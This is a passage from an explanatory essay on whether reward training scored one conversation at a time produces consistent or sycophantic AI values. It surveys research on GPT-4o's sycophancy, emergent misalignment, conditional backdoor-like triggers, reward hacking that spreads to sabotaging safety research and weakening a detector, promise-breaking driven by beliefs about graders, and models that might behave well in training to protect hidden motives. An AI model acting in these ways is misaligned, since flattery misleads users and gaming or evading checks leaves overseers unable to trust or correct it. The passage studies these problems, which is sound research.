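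Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, ran two kinds of experiment with American survey questions and simulated feedback. In the first, they trained two copies of each model, one on mostly Democratic preferences and the other on mostly Republican ones, with no information about who was asking. The two copies then gave different answers to 12 per cent of new questions for Mistral-7B and 41 per cent for the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the second, they trained a single copy on a balanced mixture of preferences and stated the user's party in every prompt. Changing the stated party then changed 19 to 24 per cent of Mistral's answers, but only 3 to 4 per cent of Qwen's. They ran the second experiment only once per model, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, the same form of feedback made Mistral's answers depend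 on the user's party far more than Qwen's, which a theory about the reward alone would not predict.

A model can learn which users to side with from clues subtler than a party label, even if few users reward it for doing so. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model on simulated thumbs-up ratings in therapy-style chats. Some simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits, and their backgrounds hinted that they were gullible or dependent. The model learned to encourage those users and give the others sound advice, even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded the encouragement.

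Real prompts often contain such clues, since many assistants add a user profile or earlier conversations to the prompt. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. These were finished models, so the result doesn't show which part of their training caused the increase.

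### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which became the best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial product. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged their impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

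OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It said the update had combined several changes that each looked useful alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs ratings, so it is uncertain how much they contributed.

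In the earlier example, a change in the weights of this kind changed the verdict in Ben's chat. The incident also supports a reply to the argument against coherent values, which is that the fault lay in what the graders preferred and had little to do with the length of the training episode. As OpenAI describes them, the reward signals rate one response at a time, including both the signal that had restrained sycophancy and the one that probably encouraged it. Neither signal compared what the model told different users.

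The company's later remedy also used a training reward. For GPT-5, it scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that sycophancy on a fixed set of test conversations fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies became 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying ones. The two models differ in many other respects, so the new reward may not account for all of the improvement.

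Collecting feedback later wouldn't necessarily reduce sycophancy. It might help, since OpenAI blamed *short-term* feedback, and Ben may give a thumbs-up tonight but regret it next month, after he has lost a friend. A rating given then might favour the truth. But the people in Cheng and colleagues' experiment wanted to return to the chatbot that endorsed them, so a company that rewarded return visits could end up with more sycophancy.

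### Correcting the reward

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction that works on one reply at a time. When the user's stance is false, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any reply that endorses it:

corrected reward = r(x, y) − λ · A(x, y), with λ = max(0, (1/s) · log(m₁ / m₀))

In the example where agreement earns 1 more than correction, m₁/m₀ is exp(s), so the penalty λ is 1 at any strength of training. This cancels that advantage exactly, and a 30 per cent base rate of agreement stays at 30 per cent. The penalised policy is the closest, measured by KL, to the policy that training would otherwise have produced, among all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the base policy does. It therefore keeps as much as possible of what the policy would have learned from the reward about everything else.

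Such a penalty makes the verdicts in the quarrel more consistent, even though it doesn't involve comparing them. In the earlier example with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the verdicts matched only about 55 per cent of the time after training. A penalty of 0.2 for siding with Ben brings the probability of siding with him in his chat back to 10 per cent. Ana's chat needs no penalty, because she is right. The verdicts now match about 90 per cent of the time, more often than before any reward training.

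The correction prevents an increase in sycophancy but doesn't remove what was already in the base policy. It also requires a program that detects agreement, and strong training may produce replies that endorse the user in ways the program misses. Shapira and colleagues proved their result but didn't test it by training a model, although they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when software picked the best of several replies. Penalising false beliefs also requires knowing which beliefs are false. The developer can look up the answer to a factual question, but someone has to decide that Ben owes Ana the money before the penalty can apply to his chat.

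## Why might a model scored one conversation at a time be consistent anyway?

Every reply comes from the same weights, so an update made after Ana's chat can change what the model tells Ben, and even what it tells a stranger about an unrelated topic. A model can therefore learn a stance that holds across conversations even if its scores never compare two of them. This counts against step 4 of the argument against coherent values, the claim that a model doesn't learn what training does not reward.

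### How an update in one chat reaches another

Suppose the model sides with Ana in her chat and earns a high score. The algorithm moves each weight a little in the direction that makes this reply more likely. For small steps, the effect on any other reply is roughly

change in log π(y′ | x′) ≈ η · [∇log π(y | x) · ∇log π(y′ | x′)]

Here y is the rewarded reply to prompt x, y′ is a reply to a different prompt x′, and η is the step size, which grows with the score. Each ∇ is a list of how much a small change in each weight would raise the log-probability of the corresponding reply. The product of the two lists is positive when the two replies depend on the weights in similar ways, and then rewarding one makes the other more likely. The product would be zero in a model with separate weights for every prompt, which the earlier proofs in effect assume.

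A toy model with two adjustable weights shows what can carry over. The weight v stands for the view that someone who drops out should pay, and s for siding with the user. The log-odds that the model says "Ana is right" are

- in Ana's chat: a · v + b · s
- in Ben's chat: a · v − b · s

The constants a and b measure how strongly the network responds to each consideration. Rewarding "Ana is right" in Ana's chat raises v in proportion to a, and s in proportion to b. The log-odds of that answer therefore rise by η(a² + b²) in her chat and change by η(a² − b²) in Ben's. If a is 2 and b is 1, they rise by 5η in Ana's chat and 3η in Ben's, so the verdict carries over to his chat. If a is 1 and b is 2, they rise by 5η in Ana's chat but fall by 3η in Ben's, so the model has learned to flatter the user.

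Shared weights can therefore carry either a verdict or sycophancy from one conversation to others, since siding with the user is as general a habit as any other. The outcome depends on what the network already responds to most strongly.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Most of the evidence on how far training spreads concerns bad behaviour. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on a fairly small set of 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code and no warning about its flaws. The model then showed what they called emergent misalignment. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

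*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts two comparisons that help explain why. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests showed no broad misalignment. Neither did models trained on the same insecure answers when the user had asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Betley and colleagues suggested that an honest assistant might write flawed code for a class, whereas giving it to an unsuspecting customer implies bad intentions.

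These models learned by imitating whole answers, which contain far more information than a score. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used reinforcement learning instead. A grader rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for insecure code or for inaccurate advice on health, law or car maintenance. Although the model received only a number for each answer, it became increasingly misaligned on other subjects. In its written reasoning, it sometimes took on a different character, such as a "bad boy persona".

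MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (November 2025) used a more realistic fault. They trained models on programming tasks with loopholes, and the models learned to reward hack, or earn the reward without doing the task. The same models also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals in other settings. Jose and Stastny (2026) replicated the effect in *Shallow Beliefs*. They gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time. Their misalignment score, an average of ten measures that included blackmail and framing a colleague, ended between 0.25 and 0.36. Models that never learned to cheat showed no such increase.

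The spread of misalignment also depended on how the training prompt described the cheating. When the prompt presented reward hacking as acceptable in this case, the model still cheated but scored about as low on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues ran a similar experiment on other models and found no measurable benefit from such prompts.

Step 4 is therefore false as stated. Scoring a model's bad car advice one conversation at a time can change what the model says about crime, even though none of the scores covered crime.

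However, the new behaviour isn't one uniform trait. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the subject of the training. They expressed each change as a fraction of the most that behaviour could have worsened. The average was 0.565 for the most susceptible model and 0.001 for the least, with no clear relation to size. The near-zero result may reflect an unusual architecture that their training method barely reached. Training on sycophantic replies worsened the other behaviours by 0.33 on average. But among pairs of models with identical misalignment rates on Betley and colleagues' original eight questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour.

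Some of the lower misalignment rates in this literature need careful interpretation. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmless data about aesthetic and scatological preferences, and 4.5 to 5.9 per cent of the coherent answers still counted as misaligned. An earlier study had found 4.0 per cent after training on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that minor features of the training data, such as reply length, could change how quickly misalignment appeared to go away. Larger effects are harder to explain this way. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, on wrong advice raised its share of misaligned answers from under 5 per cent to over 40 per cent.

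### Why a general trait can be easier to learn

A model that gave bad medical advice but behaved normally on everything else would also fit a dataset of bad medical advice. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) investigates why training tends not to produce that model. An earlier post on the same work describes a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers to general questions about 40 per cent of the time and bad advice on medical questions about 60 per cent.

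To train a narrow version, the researchers added a KL penalty for changing the model's replies on other subjects. The narrow model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time but no misaligned answers to the general questions, so a network can learn the narrow rule. But the general version fitted the medical data better with a smaller change to the weights, and adding random noise to that change worsened its performance less than it did for the narrow one. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model became generally misaligned.

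In the discussion under the post, one of the researchers suggested that this happens because the narrow model needs a filter to recognise medical questions, and imitation training penalises the filter's mistakes heavily. The loss on each answer is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. Suppose the general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.8, for an average loss of 0.22. The narrow model gives it 0.9 on 95 per cent of medical questions, but only 0.001 on the 5 per cent that its filter misses. Its average probability is higher, at about 0.86, but its average loss is 0.45, about twice the general model's.

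Another commenter doubted this because models are very good at detecting medical questions. The explanation also fits models trained by imitation better than models trained on reward. When the filter misses an answer, a reward-trained model loses only the reward for that answer, because average reward, unlike the imitation loss, has no logarithm.

Wang and colleagues offer an explanation that covers both kinds of training. They compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates the activity into features. One feature, which is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, distinguished all the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They propose that pretraining teaches a model many characters,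 and that the easiest way to fit bad advice is to make an unpleasant one more prominent. That character's other habits would then appear too, which would explain why GPT-4o, after training on bad car advice, suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that the starting model matters. The model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow training could predict how misaligned each answer would be afterwards.

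Good behaviour can spread in the same way. After Wang and colleagues trained their insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5 per cent. But these models had behaved well before they were trained on insecure code, and restoring a character may be easier than creating one. Text on the web depicts fair-minded judges as well as villains, so rewarding even-handed verdicts in disputes about money might make a model more even-handed in disputes about noisy neighbours. It also depicts loyal friends who always take your side, and rewarding flattery could strengthen that character instead.

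### One written standard for every grader

Developers try to choose the character themselves. One way is to write a document describing how the model should behave and have graders apply it in every conversation. Anthropic uses Claude's constitution like this, and OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public set of principles and rules for its models. If the same verdict is always the best reply under such a document, scoring conversations separately is enough, as the algebra showed. But if the document requires both honesty and support for the user without ranking them, a grader could approve of siding with Ana in her chat and with Ben in his.

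In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for gaps and contradictions of this kind. They took pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, and had models write requests in which the two values conflict. They also wrote versions of each request in which the user clearly favours one of the values. They put more than 300,000 of these scenarios to 12 models and scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how far it favoured each value. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 scenarios.

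They then checked five OpenAI models against the 2025 Model Spec. All five complied in 76 per cent of a random sample of scenarios. All five failed in only 0.7 per cent of scenarios where their answers were similar, but in 9.7 per cent of those where their answers differed most. If the spec were clear, one would expect the opposite, since a wide range of answers should include at least one that complies. When the researchers read such cases, they found principles that were ambiguous or contradicted each other.

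The three models that judged whether the answers complied with the Model Spec also disagreed. Each was given the entire Spec, and any two of them agreed about 70 per cent of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. The requests were deliberately difficult, and the study compared different models rather than one model's answers to two users. The disagreement still matters for training because companies use language models as graders. If two graders read a rule differently, the chatbot will learn that inconsistency from their scores.

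### Training a character

Character training aims to shape a model's general manner and outlook. Companies do it privately, but Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published a complete method in *Open Character Training*. They wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including a sarcastic, a loving and a malicious one. A larger model answered a set of prompts in character, and the model being trained answered the same prompts in its usual way. Training then made the model more likely to give the in-character answers and less likely to give its usual ones. Each comparison was between two replies to a single prompt, as in ordinary preference training.

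In the next stage, the partly trained model wrote 10,000 texts about itself, such as an encyclopedia entry on its beliefs and values, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Maiya and colleagues then trained it on these texts. A text like this describes how the model behaves with everyone, which a score for a single reply can't do.

To measure the result, the researchers asked each model to choose one of two traits and adopt it without naming it, and a judge worked out the choice from the conversation. They used 25,000 such choices to rank about 150 traits. The rankings of three open models had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training towards the same characters, so one written description made different models much more alike. The trained characters also withstood hostile prompts better than characters imposed through standing instructions or by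 adjusting the network's internal activity.

But a model with a stable character can still give inconsistent verdicts. Maiya and colleagues say that their method changes how a model speaks more than what it says. When asked where to buy steroids, the sarcastic, poetic and protective versions of one model all declined, each in its own style. One of the 11 characters was a sycophant who always agrees with the user, and a model that played it perfectly would tell Ana and Ben opposite things.

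### Teaching values before reward training

Another approach, alignment midtraining, comes between pretraining and the later stages of training. The developer continues pretraining on documents that describe how the model should behave and why, hoping that later training will build on those motives. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, using an invented world where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. Some models were trained on documents about clerks who follow a charter, a set of work-sharing rules that never mention price. Others were trained on documents about clerks who always pick the cheapest crew.

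All the models then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which the charter and the price favoured the same crew. The researchers tested them on cases where the two conflicted. With 190 million tokens of midtraining, a model trained on text about the charter followed it 90 per cent of the time, and a model trained on text about cheap crews chose the cheapest 92 per cent of the time. The examples fitted both motives equally well, so the earlier training determined which one the model followed. This resembles a tie in reward between policies, which leaves the base policy's habits in place.

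Baines and colleagues easily undid the effect by changing 2 per cent of the examples, 164 of them, so that the clerk chose the cheapest crew against the charter. The charter model then followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. So few examples could have such a large effect because the other 98 per cent gave no information about which motive should win. When the researchers chatted with the original and changed versions, both knew the charter and endorsed it at about the same rate. The changed version therefore failed the last condition for coherent values, which is that they guide action.

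Midtraining also had a limited effect on rules that the later examples never demonstrated. The examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses. Midtraining on the other two raised compliance with them from 19 to 53 per cent in a 110-billion-parameter model, and from 26 to 37 per cent in a smaller one. When reinforcement learning replaced the worked examples, midtraining made a difference of only 8 percentage points in a model that answered without reasoning first, compared with 34 after training on worked examples. Models that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheapest crew.

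The setting was artificial, most conditions had a single training run, and the leading companies may have better training methods. Results from the companies are also mixed. Baines and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which documents about Claude's constitution improved its behaviour on new agent tasks, and the gains lasted through reinforcement learning. They also cite OpenAI researchers who found that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear during reasoning training.

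Jose and Stastny found that midtraining can backfire. They trained Llama on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find bugs. The model came to approve of reward hacking and defended that view in debate. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment score ended between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents, even though a sentence with the same message in the prompt had prevented broad misalignment. The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and bad character. In a separate test, they taught the model a new association between reward hacking and certain ethical stances, and models that learned to cheat adopted those stances.

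### One trait here, another there

Models can also learn to behave differently in different contexts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual test questions, under 0.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned, even when 90 per cent of the training data was insecure code. The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the prompt look more like the training data. With this instruction, 22.3 per cent of answers were misaligned even when only 20 per cent of the mixture was insecure code.

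In another experiment, where the trigger was a topic, the team trained GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. A test that used only questions unrelated to fish would have made the model look consistently well behaved.

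Commercial models have picked up conditional habits that nobody intended. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers assemble training data from separate batches, each meant to teach one behaviour, and that models learn to treat accidental features of a batch as cues for that behaviour. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The researchers searched automatically for such failures and found some in every model they tested, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Because they searched for failures, their results don't show how often users encounter them. But the failures usually persisted when the prompts were slightly reworded, and in Tülu 3, an open model with public training data, the researchers traced several to particular patterns in the data.

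Reward training can produce the same kind of split. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* describes a model that was given identical questions under two different formatting tags. Reinforcement learning on questions with one tag drove its performance on questions with the other to zero. The researchers designed the model to do this, so the result shows that such a split is possible, but not how common it is.

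Nobody can yet reliably predict whether a given round of training will produce a general trait or a conditional one, but one condition that seems to matter is whether the training data rewards different behaviour in different contexts. When every example contains bad medical advice, learning when to behave differently doesn't help a model fit the data. With the recipes, a model can fit the data only by taking the fish into account. Contrast isn't always enough, though. In the medical experiments, even with good advice on other subjects mixed in, the model was still generally misaligned when a sixth of the data was bad. Code may be easier to distinguish from conversation than one kind of advice is from another.

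A conversation about a quarrel nearly always reveals which party the user is, so a model has the information it needs to side with whichever party it is talking to. If graders favour answers that do this, training on each new quarrel strengthens the habit.

The kind of task also affects how far training spreads. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained models to misbehave in one combination of subject (medicine, finance or sport) and task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising) at a time. Misbehaviour spread more readily to the same task on another subject than to another task on the same subject. If the same pattern holds, learning to judge the cottage quarrel should affect a model's judgement of a quarrel over theatre tickets more than its summary of the cottage quarrel. In a simpler artificial setting, Askin and colleagues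 also found that misbehaviour spread further from tasks the model had learned well.

Traits that a model shows only in certain contexts may be weaker if it learns from its own replies, as it does in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When they used the same prompt with unrelated questions, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time if it had learned from its own wrong answers, and 21.6 per cent if it had learned from another model's. They found a similar reduction in one other model but not in a third.

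A cue can be as small as a remark about the user's plans. Qureshi, introducing an interview with Owain Evans, describes a test in which Claude estimated the probability that the AI investment bubble would burst. Claude gave lower estimates when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI.

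## Does short-sighted training produce short-sighted motives?

A model could give consistent answers out of habit, or because it cares about its other conversations. Per-interaction reward gives no credit for caring about them, but a model trained on it could still learn to care, because the span of time over which training measures an action's effects can differ from the span the model cares about.

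Training is myopic, or short-sighted, if it credits an action only with near-term reward. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), ordinary training on human feedback is close to myopic when each reply counts as a single action.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

Even an algorithm designed to be myopic can learn to behave as if it looked ahead. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma, the puzzle in which each of two players gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Their learner plays against its own past. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and on the one before:

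| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more now, but it lowers the reward at the next step by 1. A myopic learner should therefore defect, even though always defecting earns −1/2 a step and always cooperating earns 0. Krueger and colleagues counted defection as passing the test, because they wanted to know whether an algorithm ignores the later effects of its actions. They had in mind systems such as news recommenders, which can make clicks easier to predict by changing what users like.

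Plain policy-gradient learners, which directly raise the probability of well-rewarded actions, passed. If the learner cooperated at the last step, its current reward is 1 higher whichever action it takes now. The learner can't see its last action, so this bonus raises the reward for cooperating and defecting equally, and on average the updates respond only to the extra 1/2 for defecting. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), the longer work that contains the discussion of two kinds of episode, gives a similar explanation, that such algorithms reinforce the better action within an episode but not whatever led to a good episode. Carlsmith was unsure of the details.

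The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often cooperated. Selection was based only on the reward from the last step of each interval, but a learner that cooperates on that step probably cooperated on the previous one too, so it tends to score 0, while a habitual defector scores −1/2. The rewards and each learner's updates were as myopic as before, so the incentive to cooperate came entirely from the choice of which learners to copy.

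Q-learning, another standard algorithm, could also fail. It keeps a running average of the reward each action has brought and usually takes the action with the higher average. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating. But the learner tends to repeat its last action, so the average for defecting comes mostly from steps that followed defection, which earn −1/2, and the average for cooperating comes mostly from steps that followed cooperation, which earn 0. In 3 of 5 runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time, even though the algorithm gave no weight to future reward.

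That figure overstates how common the failure was. Of the full set of 30 runs, 10 ended in cooperation, and only after the researchers had given the learner a bad first memory of defecting and started it as if it had just cooperated. Without this setup, it always learned to defect. But when it learned to cooperate, the cooperation lasted through runs of 50,000 steps.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates then improves the next reward of the learner that replaces it, not its own. Under population-based training, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of the plain learners, although small populations with the shortest interval still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. With swapping, none of the Q-learning runs produced mostly cooperative behaviour.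 Swapping didn't work in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had sped up changes in users' interests and in who used the service. Krueger and colleagues thought it was unsuitable there because the copies of the simulation diverge and begin to need different recommendations.

These are toy results. The policy-gradient learner in the dilemma has one adjustable number, whereas a language model has billions. Later theory partly explains the Q-learning result. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) proved that learners of this type can converge to a policy only if every action the policy takes is the best one available, given that the learner follows that policy. Constant cooperation fails this condition because a learner that always cooperated could gain 1/2 at any step by defecting. The cooperative runs fit the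 theorem because the averages for the two actions stayed almost equal and the learner still defected 10 to 20 per cent of the time.

For a chatbot, the dilemma arises only if one conversation can affect the reward in another. In the standard set-up, the model's reply doesn't affect which prompt comes next, so this doesn't happen. It can happen if a company keeps training on live users, whose next message depends on the last reply, or if it trains several versions and keeps the one whose users return most often. Carlsmith includes researchers' choices among algorithms in this kind of selection, but expects it to be much weaker than direct updates to the weights. Such selection would also favour whatever works best over many conversations, which could be candour or flattery.

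### Motives can reach further than the reward

A model could also come to care about distant effects without any reward for doing so. Carlsmith's main reason to expect this is that goals don't have time limits by default. A model given five minutes for each math problem in training might learn to want the problem solved, and the time limit gives it no reason to stop wanting that after five minutes. Carlsmith draws an analogy to evolution, which has run for a few billion years and so can't have selected anyone for their effects a trillion years from now, yet some people plan for that future.

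On the other side, training penalises a far-reaching goal whenever pursuing it reduces reward in the current episode. If the mathematics model spent its five minutes writing an appeal for someone to solve the problem within the next century, it would score nothing. Training doesn't penalise the far-reaching goal when the short and long versions lead to the same actions, which may be most of the time. Carlsmith also doubts that a model would measure time as developers do. It might count tokens or steps, in which case the boundary between two conversations might not figure in its goals.

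A developer can use short episodes to teach a long-term goal. Carlsmith imagines a company that immediately rewards its model for actions that seem likely to raise profits over many years. The model might learn to seek the evaluator's approval, but if the evaluator is good enough, the best-scoring policy could be to actually pursue long-term profit. Similarly, in a training method called MONA, an overseer judges the long-run merit of each step, while the algorithm optimizes each step only for its immediate reward.

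A model's motives can also concern less than a whole episode. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a model that cares only about the reward credited to its current action. When an episode gets a single score at the end, every action receives that score, so this model behaves just like one that cares about the whole episode, and training on such scores can't select for one over the other.

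### Does reward itself become the goal?

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that a model trained on reward need not come to want reward. If it did, one could predict its stances from the scores. Reward makes the computations that led to it more likely to recur. If a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in the bin, the robot has mostly been processing facts about rubbish and bins, so the updates strengthen its tendency to notice rubbish and put it away. It need not start wanting the button pressed.

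Turner argued that selecting for models that get high reward need not produce models that seek reward, because training equally favours all motives that lead to the same reward. If an agent earns reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success, but few people make that their main aim.

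Turner's argument covers policy-gradient methods, which most reward training of chatbots uses. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of other reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner accepts that some algorithms, given enough exploration, must converge on the policy with the highest reward, but denies that anyone would train a real-world system that way, because a system that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

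Turner later conceded part of the case in a follow-up post, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. A robot starting from scratch has no concept of reward to reinforce, Turner wrote, but a language model has read about reward before its reward training begins, so thoughts about earning reward can occur early and training can strengthen them. Turner still expected that ordinary training would not produce a model that puts reward above everything else. In an Anthropic experiment that gradually led Claude towards editing its own reward function, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. On this view, most of what people call reward hacking is finding an unintended way to pass the test. A commenter under the post thought that Turner had conceded too little, because models like OpenAI's o3 seem to want to "solve the task" in a sense closer to what the tests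 reward than to what people intend.

In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a more direct test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented articles and papers. One copy's documents described graders who reward finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who want honesty, while the other's described the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a programming task that it couldn't finish without a restricted tool, and required it to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

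The models came from a training run of o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. During the run, the model's promise-keeping came to depend heavily on what it believed about its graders. A late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that graders reward finishing the task, and 9 per cent of the time if it had learned that they reward honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Training a different model to reward hack also made it more responsive to graders' supposed preferences in programming style, with the average shift towards those preferences rising from 33 to 86 percentage points.

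This is strong evidence against the idea that reward training only builds habits that make no reference to reward, but weaker evidence that reward is the model's final goal. Højmark and colleagues measure whether beliefs about the grader change behaviour, and a model could follow the grader as an end in itself or as a means to something else. The promise test also doesn't show that the model is a reward optimiser by Turner's definition, which is an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. The model that breaks its promise still finishes the task. One of Højmark and colleagues' transcripts comes closer to meeting that definition. A user asked for an odd number, stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. They picked that transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how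 common such behaviour is.

Højmark and colleagues also expect reward-seeking to vary with the setting. A model might rely on learned habits of pleasing users in ordinary chats but reason about graders in programming tasks that resemble its training. If so, its honesty could have different causes when it advises Ana and when it manages her bank account.

### How far would a reward-seeker look?

A model that values reward for its own sake might seek a high score only for the current episode (on-episode reward-seeking) or high scores for every conversation that runs on the same weights (beyond-episode reward-seeking). The two differ mainly in what the model counts as itself.

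A model might take the wider view at first, because text on the web usually refers to an AI by its model name, as one thing rather than millions of separate conversations. Character training may add to this by teaching the model a stable identity that every conversation shares. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to reward hack and then had it write a prompt for detecting reward hacking. The model reasoned about how to weaken the detector. Nobody was going to use the detector on that episode, so the sabotage could only have helped other episodes. But a model trained to reward hack is poor evidence about ordinary models.

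Training selects against a beyond-episode motive only when episodes interact. Suppose that after each task the model gets a separate score for confessing honestly to any cheating. A beyond-episode reward-seeker might hide a trick so that developers don't block it in future, and would lose points on the confession. An on-episode reward-seeker would confess and earn those points. Similarly, when several copies of a model work on the same software and each earns a score for its own part, a copy that stops to help the others scores lower. Most current reward training contains few interactions like these, so a beyond-episode motive could survive while losing little reward. Such interactions may become more common as developers train agents in teams.

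Where the pressure exists, it could narrow the model's motive. This may take only a small change to the weights, because the model would still want reward and would change only its idea of whose reward counts. The model could instead learn to behave well during training so that its wider motive survives. Developers' tests might favour models that do this. Redwood Research describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own reward in a sealed environment. If it believes the offer, a model that cares only about the current episode has every reason to accept, which would reveal its motive. A model that cares about later episodes has a reason to decline, because its developers might not release it if it accepted.

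Researchers who weighed these considerations in 2026 gave tentative odds for models in the near future, assuming a model seeks reward for its own sake. They put 55 per cent on it seeking reward only within the current episode and 45 per cent on it seeking reward beyond the episode, made up of 20 per cent for a kind that does nothing to protect its motive and 25 per cent for a kind that does protect it. These odds are untested judgements about models that may never exist. Still, the near-even split is a reason not to assume that short-sighted scores automatically produce short-sighted motives.

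### Caring about other conversations doesn't make answers agree

Whether a model cares about its other conversations is largely independent of whether it gives Ana and Ben the same verdict. In the earlier example, Ana is in the right, and siding with each narrator earns a total reward of 1.6, while telling both the truth earns 1.4. An on-episode reward-seeker sides with Ana in her chat but with Ben in his, because siding with Ben scores higher there. A beyond-episode reward-seeker wants the highest total, so it gives the same contradictory answers as long as neither chat affects the other.

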